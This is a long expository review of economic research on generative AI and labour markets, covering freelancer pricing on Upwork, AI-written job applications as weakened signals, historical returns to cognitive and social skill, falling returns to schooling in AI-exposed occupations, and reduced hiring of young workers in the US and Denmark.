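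*Verified, not generated* offers a plausible explanation for the difference. Gaps shrank where the AI had expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. They grew where users had to decide how much of its advice to accept, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did when they had to pick out the good ideas from open-ended suggestions. In the model, AI standardises how answers are written, but judging them still depends on the user's know-how.

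How much AI narrows the gap in skill between workers also depends on how similar their usual work is to the new task. *The GenAI Wall Effect* describes an experiment at a large British firm in which people attempted the core tasks of another occupation. AI helped people from neighbouring occupations catch up with the insiders more than it helped people from distant ones, and it helped more with planning the work than with carrying it out. An employer could therefore use AI to replace a specialist more easily with someone from a neighbouring occupation than with someone from a distant one.

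The newer tools may favour experience more than the older ones did. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a study by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more of AI agents' work than novices did, while novices accepted more from tools that only complete a line of code. An agent needs clear instructions and somebody who can recognise a bad result. But this advantage could shrink again as agents make fewer mistakes. Most of the experiments also used models far weaker than those now on sale.

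### Skill and price on Upwork

An experiment can show that AI makes people's work more alike, but not whether buyers then give less weight to skill. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) test for this in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, using data from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They follow 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

The analysis sorts the information in a freelancer's profile into four groups. Three are signals of human capital: how freelancers describe themselves, their credentials, and their reputation on the site. The fourth is the hourly rate they ask for.

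1. For each quarter, a statistical model uses the four groups to predict how many contracts each freelancer wins.
2. Siddiq and Zhang divide each prediction among the groups. They do this with Shapley values, which measure how much a group changes the prediction on average when they add it to every possible combination of the others.
3. They compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in work with high and low AI exposure. Exposure is the share of tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. It ranges from zero for audio and music production to 0.80 for legal translation.

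The table shows the changes in the most exposed work relative to work with no exposure.

| | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human-capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients now rely less on evidence of skill and more on price. Reliance on self-description, credentials and reputation has fallen by almost equal amounts, and the changes are still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

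The 7.8% is a change in predicted contracts, so it does not mean that clients give credentials 7.8% less weight. The contributions also have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand for exposed work fell, at least one contribution had to fall too. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and find it more telling that the contribution of price rose.

Even that result has another possible explanation. A profile shows what kind of work someone does as well as how good they are at it. If clients need fewer translations, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, even if clients care as much as ever about finding a good one. The main statistical model also uses a single set of weights for all kinds of work in each quarter. The contribution of price could therefore have risen because low rates became more attractive across the whole site and freelancers in exposed work already charged less.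 When Siddiq and Zhang tried a more flexible model, the contribution of skill signals still fell.

Two further tests avoid most of this difficulty because they compare freelancers directly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong signals won more contracts than those with weak ones. This lead shrank by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the final year. Demand also moved from expensive freelancers towards cheap ones. That shift was 3.2% over the whole period, which could be chance, and a statistically significant 7.9% in the final year. The shift is hard to explain if clients treated a high price as a sign of quality.

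### What a single snapshot can miss

Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles only once, in March 2026. They could reconstruct each person's reputation quarter by quarter from past contracts, but all other profile data is as it stood on that date. A freelancer who halved their rate in 2024 appears to have charged the lower rate since 2021, and one who rewrote their profile appears to have used the new text all along. They find that rates vary much more between people than over time, which makes the problem smaller.

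The study's data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, so if many skilled translators gave up and left, their losses are missing too. The contribution of price was already changing slightly before ChatGPT, by about a seventh of the later effect. Because 61% of the contracts had a fixed price, the posted hourly rate is only a rough guide to what clients paid.

The study suggests, with some uncertainty, that buyers in exposed work have begun to treat freelancers as closer substitutes for one another. It cannot show that this commoditisation then reduced anybody's pay, because it measures contracts and not earnings. It also does not test the next step, the bargaining mechanism in the model of Fukui and colleagues, which requires a durable job that a firm can refill. An Upwork client often wants only one logo or one translation.

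### Signals that no longer reveal ability

Employers may also stop paying for skill because they can no longer see it. Workers then differ in skill as much as before, and the difference still matters for the job, but the best workers have lost a way to prove their skill.

Cover letters used to be informative partly because they took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send a short written application with each bid. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After workers adopted language models, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers became much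 less willing to pay for it.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost out because they tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price. Ratings and other visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were little help to employers.

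*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines the same site after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored application. Employers could not see who had used it. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%, and it also fell for applications written without the tool. Employers who had hired recently reacted most, perhaps because they noticed the change in the applications.

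These employers turned to workers' records instead. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The site's design may explain some of this increase, because the score also determines the order in which employers see applications. If employers do rely more on past work, newcomers will find it harder to get started, however able they are.

Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages, whereas the simulation showed a 5% fall. The two results are compatible because the simulation removed written applications as a signal entirely, while on the real site their connection with replies fell by about half. The data also end in September 2023, and Cui and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

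Their result on reputation seems to conflict with Siddiq and Zhang's finding that reputation counted for less. But Cui and colleagues looked at which applicant gets a reply for a given job, while Siddiq and Zhang looked at how many contracts a person wins in total, which also depends on demand for the occupation. Employers may also have turned to reputation when letters became worthless, then lost interest in it as AI made the work more similar. Neither study can confirm this second explanation, since they cover different sites and mostly different years.

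Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. In their model, when AI is fairly expensive, less able workers buy some of what they submit, and the most able have to produce more than before to stand out. As the price approaches zero, the most able work less because the extra effort is no longer worthwhile, and people learn less because they practise less. If the submitted work is useful only as proof of ability, like an exam essay, workers lose and any gain goes to the companies that sell the AI. If the work is useful in itself, workers can be better off if AI is cheap enough.

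Institutions can respond by checking ability directly. The accountancy body ACCA, for example, moved its exams to test centres from March 2026 where centres were available. Such checks can restore the reward for ability only where ability still affects the work. If AI has made a good accountant's output much like an average one's, an employer has little reason to pay the good accountant more, even if it can tell the two accountants apart.

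## Pay for cognitive and social skills before generative AI

In the United States, the extra pay for a university degree stopped growing years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The extra pay for measured mental ability had probably weakened too, while the extra pay for social skill had risen. Researchers who ignore these trends could credit AI with changes that began long before it.

### The race between education and technology

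The college premium is the extra pay that graduates get compared with people who left education after high school. Economists usually explain it as a race in which technology raises demand for graduates while universities raise their supply. In the simplest version of the model,

% change in pay ratio = (% growth in relative demand − % growth in relative supply) ÷ σ,

for small changes. The pay ratio is graduates' pay divided by other workers' pay. Relative supply is the number of graduates per non-graduate, relative demand is the number employers would want if the pay ratio did not change, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups.

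Suppose graduates earn 1.5 times as much as other workers, σ is 1.5, and demand and supply both grow by 4% a year. The pay ratio stays at 1.5. If supply growth slows to 2.5%, the ratio rises by 1% a year and reaches 1.83 after 20 years, even though technological change has not sped up.

Something like this happened in the United States after 1980, according to Katz (2025) in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a talk to central bankers that August. Americans born in 1951 had 13.2 years of schooling by age 30, 5.9 more than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years a decade. The gain slowed to 0.27 years a decade between the 1951 and 1993 cohorts. Katz attributes about three quarters of the difference between the period after 1980 and the four decades before it to slower growth in the supply of graduates, and one quarter to faster growth in demand.

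The model fits this century less well. Rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33% from 2000 to 2023. Katz finds that the college premium rose until about 2015 and has been flat since, while overall wage inequality has narrowed modestly. *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* dates the flattening earlier, with pay gaps essentially unchanged between 2010 and 2015. INET's hostile essay *Labor Day 2025 the great crash of the economists* (2025) says the premium has barely risen since 2000 and treats this as a failure of the theory. Katz concedes part of the point, since the model predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than graduates receive.

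### Why the premium stopped growing

The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* argues that the premium stopped rising because employers have found it easier to replace graduates with other workers, which means a higher σ in the formula. If demand outgrows supply by 1.5 points a year, the pay ratio rises by 1% a year when σ is 1.5, but by only 0.5% when σ is 3. A glut of graduates is not a good explanation, because the paper points out that their growing number held down their pay by similar amounts in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, and in the 2010s, when it was not.

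*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* suggests one way this could happen. In its model, skilled workers are better at learning new technologies, but each technology becomes standardised as it ages, and other people can then use it. The premium therefore depends on a steady flow of technologies that are still hard to use. Text data show that the flow of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. The standardisation resembles that of tasks in Fukui and colleagues' model, but it happens to whole technologies over decades.

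Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible causes of the gap that has opened since the pandemic between the premium and the model's prediction, and puts a question mark after each. Generative AI cannot have started the flattening, which began before generative AI by all of the proposed dates.

### Test scores and pay

Test scores measure how well people think more accurately than degrees do, and two American surveys let researchers compare generations. One first interviewed people aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and the other first interviewed people aged 12 to 16 in 1997. Both groups took the test that the American armed forces use to screen recruits. In 2014, Castex and Kogan Dechter compared the two groups' pay in early adulthood and found that a high score brought a smaller pay advantage in the 1997 group.

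In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming repeated the comparison for full-time workers aged 25 to 33 and added a measure of social skill. The table shows how much more people earned if they scored one standard deviation higher.

| | 1979 survey | 1997 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Cognitive skill, among people with equal schooling | 12.9% | 6.8% |
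| Social skill | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Social skill, among people with equal schooling | 1.5% | 3.4% |

The fall in the return to cognitive skill may be partly a statistical effect. Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, explain that a single estimate of the return averages the value of an extra point over the whole range of scores, with weights that depend on how the scores are spread. Suppose an extra point adds 0.2% to pay at the bottom of the range and 0.9% elsewhere. The average is 0.76% if the bottom gets a fifth of the weight and 0.55% if it gets half, even though the value of an extra point at each score is the same in both cases.

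The younger group had more very low scores. Among white men, each extra point added 0.68% to pay in the older group and 0.46% in the younger. When Hellerstein and colleagues gave the younger men the older men's spread of scores, the younger men's gain per point rose to 0.69%, which eliminated the decline between the groups.

This weakens the evidence for a general decline but doesn't refute it. For white women, the ordinary estimates show almost no fall, from 0.83% to 0.79%, but the same adjustment makes the fall larger, to 0.70%. The adjustment also uses only test scores and ignores schooling. Among white men with equal schooling, the unadjusted return fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. The samples are small, with about 1,500 to 2,200 people in each group. Hellerstein and colleagues also cite a study by Catherine Weinberger in which the return to mathematics scores was higher for Americans who finished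 school in 1992 than for those who finished in 1972.

### Demand for cognitive work after 2000

Weaker demand for cognitive skills should also show up in the jobs people get. Beaudry, Green and Sand, in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, studied employment among Americans aged 25 to 54 up to 2013, counting managers, professionals and technicians as cognitive workers. They compared the growth in cognitive employment with the growth they would expect from rising education alone. Until about 2000, cognitive employment grew faster than expected. Afterwards it stalled, although education kept rising at a similar rate.

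Their explanation is that computers raised demand for skilled workers only temporarily. Firms needed many skilled people to install the new systems and reorganise work around them, but fewer to keep everything running. Investment in information technology fits this explanation. It rose as a share of GDP until 2000 and then fell, with spending on software levelling off. The pattern in consulting also fits, because the share of young graduates in cognitive jobs would not have fallen if management and computer services had kept growing as they did in the 1990s.

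Graduates who could not find cognitive work took clerical and service jobs, pushing less educated people into even lower-level jobs or out of work. Kording and Marinescu's model predicts similar crowding from AI, so the presence of graduates in lower-level jobs today is not enough to show that AI put them there. Beaudry and colleagues admit that the employment figures could instead reflect an unusually large boom that peaked in 2000, between two severe recessions.

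Deming disputes that demand weakened for all kinds of cognitive work. The share of American employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose by 1.33 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, then fell by 0.12 points by 2012. But the share in other managerial and professional jobs rose by 2.87 points between 2000 and 2012, more than in the 1990s. The fastest-growing of these jobs, such as management, teaching, nursing and law, all involve a lot of dealing with people. The disagreement is probably partly about measurement, because Deming looks at shares of existing jobs, while Beaudry and colleagues look at employment rates, and a smaller share of Americans had a job after 2000.

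### Why social skill began to pay more

Deming sorted all American occupations by whether they need above-average mathematics, above-average social skill, both or neither.

| Type of job | Change in share of employment, 1980–2012 | Change in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| High social, high maths | +7.2 points | +26% |
| High social, low maths | +4.6 points | |
| Low social, high maths | −3.3 points | +5.9% |

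Pay in the third group grew much less than pay in jobs that needed both skills. A shortage of technical workers should have pushed their pay up, so it probably does not explain why the group shrank.

Deming's explanation starts from the gains colleagues make by swapping tasks. Suppose Ana can do an analysis in one hour and write it up in three, while Ben needs three hours for an analysis and one for writing. Working alone, each takes four hours to produce a report. If Ana does both analyses and Ben writes both reports, each works for only two hours. But they also have to explain things to each other. If that takes each of them half an hour, the swap still saves each an hour and a half. If explanations and misunderstandings take up more than two hours each, they are better off working alone.

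In the model, social skill is whatever lowers this cost. It is worth more to productive people, because the time they save is worth more, and in jobs with varied tasks, where colleagues differ more in what they do well. Deming argues that computers took over routine work and left people with more varied jobs, which raised the reward for working well with others. When people in the 1979 survey moved to jobs that needed more social skill, their pay rose, and it rose more than twice as much for those whose own social skill was one standard deviation above average.

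The comparison between generations is less secure than these results. It measures social skill by people's own answers to two questions about how sociable or extraverted they are, which is not the same as being good at teamwork. The questions also differ between the two surveys, and Hellerstein and colleagues doubt that the surveys contain any consistent measure of social skill. Some of the rise from 2.0% to 3.7% could therefore come from the change in questions.

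### Psychologists' ratings of Swedish conscripts

Sweden has better data, because its army assessed nearly every young man in much the same way for three decades. At 18 or 19, the men took a test of reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each man for 25 minutes and scored his non-cognitive skill, which covers social maturity, perseverance, stress tolerance and ability to function in a group. Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, matched these scores to the men's earnings at ages 38 to 42, between 1992 and 2013.

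In the private sector, the extra pay for one standard deviation of non-cognitive skill roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. Most of the increase came in the second half of the 1990s. The return to cognitive skill rose less in those years and fell after 2000. Edin and colleagues call that fall modest in the published version of their study.

Castex and Dechter linked the American decline to a closer connection between ability and schooling, which means test scores add less information beyond schooling. That explanation does not fit Sweden, where the correlation between cognitive skill and years of schooling barely changed, from 0.51 in 1995 to 0.52 in 2010.

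Edin and colleagues attribute the rise in pay for non-cognitive skill mainly to demand. Occupations where its relative pay rose most also came to use relatively more of it, whereas a fall in supply would have raised its pay and reduced its use. Its relative pay also rose more in industries and occupations with more offshoring and more investment in information technology. This is evidence for the argument about AI because it links earlier cheap information processing to higher pay for a different kind of skill.

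The gains were largest for men at or above the 90th percentile of pay, and about half of the increase came from differences in pay between occupations. The higher return to non-cognitive skill accounts for 43% of the growth in the pay gap between the top and bottom tenths of men in the data between 1995 and 2010. The data cover only men. The interview score also mixes social skill with drive and calmness under pressure, so we can't tell which of these traits employers were paying for.

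### What numeracy still earned

Employers were still paying for cognitive skill. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2013) used an international survey that tests adults directly. Prime-age workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18% more on average. The figure was 28% in the United States, the highest of any country in the study, and between 12% and 15% in the Nordic countries. Returns were lower where unions, job protection and the public sector were stronger, so pay for skill depends on institutions as well as technology.

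The OECD repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz find that a one standard deviation increase in numeracy was associated with 11% higher pay, and a one standard deviation increase in schooling, about three years, with 15%. An earlier analysis of the same data, OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, found 9% and 16%. The numeracy figures can't be set against the earlier 18% to measure a decline, because they compare people with equal schooling and adjust for many features of their jobs. When estimated on a comparable basis, the link between schooling and pay weakened by 2.2 percentage points in about a decade.

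These are correlations, and part of the weakening may be temporary. Most countries in the first round were recovering from the financial crisis, while labour shortages in 2022 and 2023 may have helped people with fewer qualifications. Much of the higher pay comes from getting into better-paid occupations. Among people in the same occupation, scoring one standard deviation higher in numeracy was associated with only 7% higher pay.

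### Social skill as a complement to thinking

Employers in two countries with very different labour markets were paying more for social skill well before generative AI. This supports one part of the case for differentiation, because the idea that social skill gains value as machines process more information is based on past pay as well as forecasts.

But the gains went largely to people who also had cognitive skill. The jobs that grew most needed both mathematics and social skill. In Sweden, an additional standard deviation of cognitive skill was worth 11.4% in pay on average over the period, compared with 9.8% for non-cognitive skill, though non-cognitive skill was worth more among men with equal education. Lassébie and colleagues find that numeracy pays more in workplaces where people cooperate closely and have more freedom to decide how they work. Deming finds that cognitive and social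 skill raise each other's value among prime-age workers as a whole, but not in the comparison of the two younger groups. These results show that combining the skills is rewarded, but they don't show what social skill would earn if thinking became cheap.

In Deming's model, AI could raise or lower the return to social skill. If AI makes people more productive but leaves them good at different things, they gain more from working together, and social skill should pay more. But the experiments in the previous section often found that AI narrows differences between workers. If AI lets both Ana and Ben do an analysis in an hour and write it up in another, each can finish a report alone in two hours, and they save no time by trading tasks, even if they work well together.

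## Pay and hiring since generative AI

If AI has lowered the value of human thinking, the extra pay workers get for schooling should have shrunk since ChatGPT's release, especially in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) test this in *Practice Makes Perfect*, using wages from January 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. They rank occupations by a 2021 index of how much the abilities each one needs overlap with what AI can do. The most exposed quarter includes software developers, accountants, secretaries and lawyers, and the least exposed includes truck drivers, cleaners and waiters.

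Within each occupation, they estimate how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling, and compare how this return changed in the two groups after November 2022. The college premium had already stopped growing by then, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have been hard to interpret. The table gives the return in log points, each roughly 1%.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
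|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 7.48 | 6.94 | −0.54 |
| Least exposed occupations | 1.70 | 1.71 | +0.01 |

The return to schooling therefore fell by 0.55 log points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. In an exposed occupation, someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague used to earn about 35% more and now earns about 32% more. If the colleague earns $60,000, the better-educated worker now earns $79,200 instead of $80,900.

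These figures leave out much of the gain from a degree, because a degree also helps graduates enter better-paid occupations. Comparing people across all the exposed occupations, Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that each extra year of schooling went with 11.5 log points more pay before ChatGPT, or about 58% more for four years. That return then fell by 0.34 log points relative to the least exposed group, a change small enough to be due to chance.

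In exposed occupations, the pay gain from an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years out of education and fell by 0.12 log points for those 25 years out. The change turns from positive to negative at about 18 years, although estimates using more flexible curves range from 13 to 19 years.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a shift in favour of less-experienced workers, but people in mid-career did best. Pay reflects all the years a person has worked, and a beginner has not yet worked the years that gained value. The changes along the fitted curve add up to a gain, relative to a complete beginner, of about 2% for a worker with 10 years' experience, almost 3% for one with 18 years and nothing for one with 36 years.

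### When machines supply codified knowledge

The paper explains these changes with a model in which workers get codified knowledge from school and tacit knowledge from practice, and AI adds codified knowledge to what they already have.

Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and a better-educated colleague has 12, which is 20% more. If AI gives each of them another 10 units, they have 20 and 22, and the colleague's lead is only 10%. Both may produce more than before, but schooling now makes less difference between them. In the model,

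return to a year of schooling = λ × θ × h,

where λ is how fast schooling adds to a person's codified knowledge, θ is the weight of codified knowledge in production, and h is the share of it that comes from the worker and not from AI. If λ is 15% and θ is 0.5, the return is 7.5% when AI supplies nothing, and about 7% when AI supplies 7% of the codified knowledge. If θ stays constant, then, the measured fall in pay for schooling is what the model would give if AI had taken over about a fourteenth of the codified knowledge used in exposed jobs.

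The prediction about experience also depends on codified and tacit knowledge being gross complements, so that plentiful codified knowledge makes practical judgement more valuable. This effect is largest early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice. The model also assumes that some experience consists of routines for older tools and loses value when the tools change, which explains the loss later in a career.

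The data fit this account but are only a weak test of it. Nobody has measured whether the two kinds of knowledge are complements in these jobs, or how quickly old routines lose value. In the model, a late-career fall is possible but not inevitable. Years of schooling are also a crude measure of codified knowledge, since an engineering degree and a literature degree count the same.

### How secure the estimate is

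Returns to schooling in the two groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, which supports the comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also ran the analysis on data from 2018 to 2021 as if the release had happened in January 2020. They found a change of only −0.02 log points, so the method does not produce a fall every time something disrupts office work. The table shows how the estimate responds to other changes.

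| Version of the analysis | Change in return to a year of schooling (log points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| Leaving out computer and mathematical jobs | −0.49 |
| Letting each occupation have its own earlier returns | −0.58 |
| Applying one pay cap in every month | −0.53 |
| Using the Census Bureau's recorded values for top earners | −0.09 |
| Ranking jobs by the tasks language models could speed up | −0.42 |
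| Ranking jobs by exposure to image generation | −0.70 |
| Ranking jobs by exposure to language modelling | −0.14 |

The −0.09 arises because the survey does not report high earners' exact pay. Until March 2023 it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week as earning that amount. It then began replacing high earners' pay with the average for the top 3%. The rules affect 11.5% of workers in the exposed group and 0.7% in the other group. The main estimate treats pay above the cap as unknown and infers it by assuming that the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve among similar people.

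Using the recorded averages instead makes schooling look more valuable after the rule change, because the best-educated workers are the most likely to receive these high values. That test is probably too harsh, and applying one cap throughout returns the estimate to −0.53. But every version that shows a large fall relies on the bell curve to fill in pay that the survey does not reveal. The new rules may also help explain why raw average pay rose more in the most exposed occupations (28%) than in the least exposed (24%), even though the paper estimates that a graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed job earns about 3% less than they otherwise would.

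The last row of the table is harder to explain. ChatGPT is a language model, so jobs exposed to language modelling should show the effect most clearly, but the fall in those jobs is small and could be due to chance. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the split between language and images as exploratory because the two rankings overlap heavily. The early-career gain from experience also depends on which ranking is used, and it almost disappears in the one based on tasks.

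The timing is also odd. The return to schooling was 0.91 log points lower in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised around AI, but only 0.35 lower in the second year and 0.12 lower in the third. It was 1.01 lower from November 2025 to June 2026. Only the first and last of these gaps differ clearly from zero.

Finally, the paper compares the least exposed quarter of occupations with the next quarter up, where AI should have had little effect, and finds a fall of 0.49. This shows that something other than AI can produce a fall of that size. It does not refute the main result, because the gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT. A 2026 working paper by Absawy uses the same survey and finds that the education premium rose with AI exposure. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from how the two studies treat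 top earners.

### When theory predicts a higher skill premium

AI does not have to lower the skill premium. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, model an economy in which robots can do routine work, AI can do expert work, and each competes with the people who do that work. Their result comes down to

premium with AI = premium without AI × B^(γ/φ − 1).

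B measures how much AI adds to expert work, and equals 1 if AI adds nothing. φ is higher when AI can more easily replace skilled workers, and γ is higher when expert work can more easily replace routine work.

Suppose skilled workers earn twice as much as routine workers before AI, B is 1.5 and γ is 1/3. If φ is 1/2, AI replaces skilled workers fairly easily and the pay ratio falls from 2.00 to 1.75. If φ is 1/4, the ratio rises to 2.29, because the extra expert work replaces routine workers more easily than AI replaces skilled workers. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on which substitution is easier, and Bloom and colleagues say that economists still need reliable estimates of both.

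They choose values for their own illustration that make the premium fall. It drops from 2.00 to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as America's industrial robots, and to 1.52 when it is worth twice as much. We should not take these numbers literally, because half the value of the robots is $8.65 billion, and Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. With $100 billion of AI, the same formula gives a premium of 1.36, a far larger fall than anything in the wage data.

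Bloom and colleagues also point out that other factors will change alongside AI. More robots would push the premium back up by lowering pay for routine work, and growth in the number of graduates would affect it too.

### Fewer first jobs

Employers who need less human thinking can also keep pay the same and hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample includes the same firms throughout, from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

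Employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

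The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The firms are not dismissing young staff faster than before, and people leave jobs less often than they did in 2022, in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use records of conversations with the AI model Claude, grouped by whether people hand a task over to the AI or get its help doing the task themselves. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to hand tasks over. It did not fall with greater use of AI for help, and employment of people over 40 rose slightly with such use. We would expect this pattern if AI substitutes for some workers and complements others, as in the models of earlier sections.

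Pay changed little in comparison. Growth in base pay differs little between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relation to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so a fall in demand for workers may reduce hiring before it reduces pay.

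Official records support the general picture. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states and finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed ones. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarises research that again finds a link between exposure and employment only among the young. Their employment fell mainly because fewer of them moved into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate. The effect on total unemployment has been slight.

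### Other reasons for the gap

Higher interest rates may have contributed to the relative fall in young people's employment, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 percentage points. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, but not for the sudden drop in hiring.

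That drop came immediately after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Few firms could have handed entry-level work to a chatbot within weeks, though some may have held back from hiring because of what they expected it to do.

Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. That leaves relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. A correction should have stopped at the old level, which the exposed occupations had reached by late 2022. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, so layoffs in the technology industry are not the main cause.

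Education matters more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In the firms they can follow only from 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The data are consistent with two explanations. AI may mainly affect work that uses knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Or something else, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates.

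Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent effect of AI is due to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire people who need training. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements and find that remote work accounts for much of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply a similar method to payroll records and still find an effect of AI exposure.

The size of the gap also depends on which firms are in the data. The ADP sample contains only firms that survived, and they are larger than average. The next table compares this sample with the American Community Survey, a large official survey, for 2022 to 2024. It shows employment growth among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

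| | ADP payrolls | Official survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The overall difference in the official survey could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for the white-collar industries where AI should matter most, but very different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the discrepancy comes from a 2024 revision of the survey's population estimates. Young people who would once have joined a large company may also have found AI-exposed jobs elsewhere. If so, the payroll figures overstate the loss of jobs among young people as a whole.

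Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the paper, they add that since they improved their data, estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### Denmark and Australia

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides a more direct test by linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. The survey covered eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers.

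Chatbots were already widely used. In workplaces that encouraged their use, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% used one every day, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no differently for workers who used chatbots than for similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Even daily users and workers who reported large time savings had neither gained nor lost.

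Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people moved to shift the average.

Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if chatbots were replacing young workers, employment would presumably have fallen faster at the workplaces that encourage their use.

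The test is inconclusive because it compares employers with each other, so it could miss effects that are equally large for adopters and non-adopters. This could happen if every employer hires fewer juniors in anticipation of better AI, or if a law firm loses work because its clients now draft their own contracts with a chatbot. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own. But the shorter period does not fully explain the different results, because the American payroll gap was already large by then.

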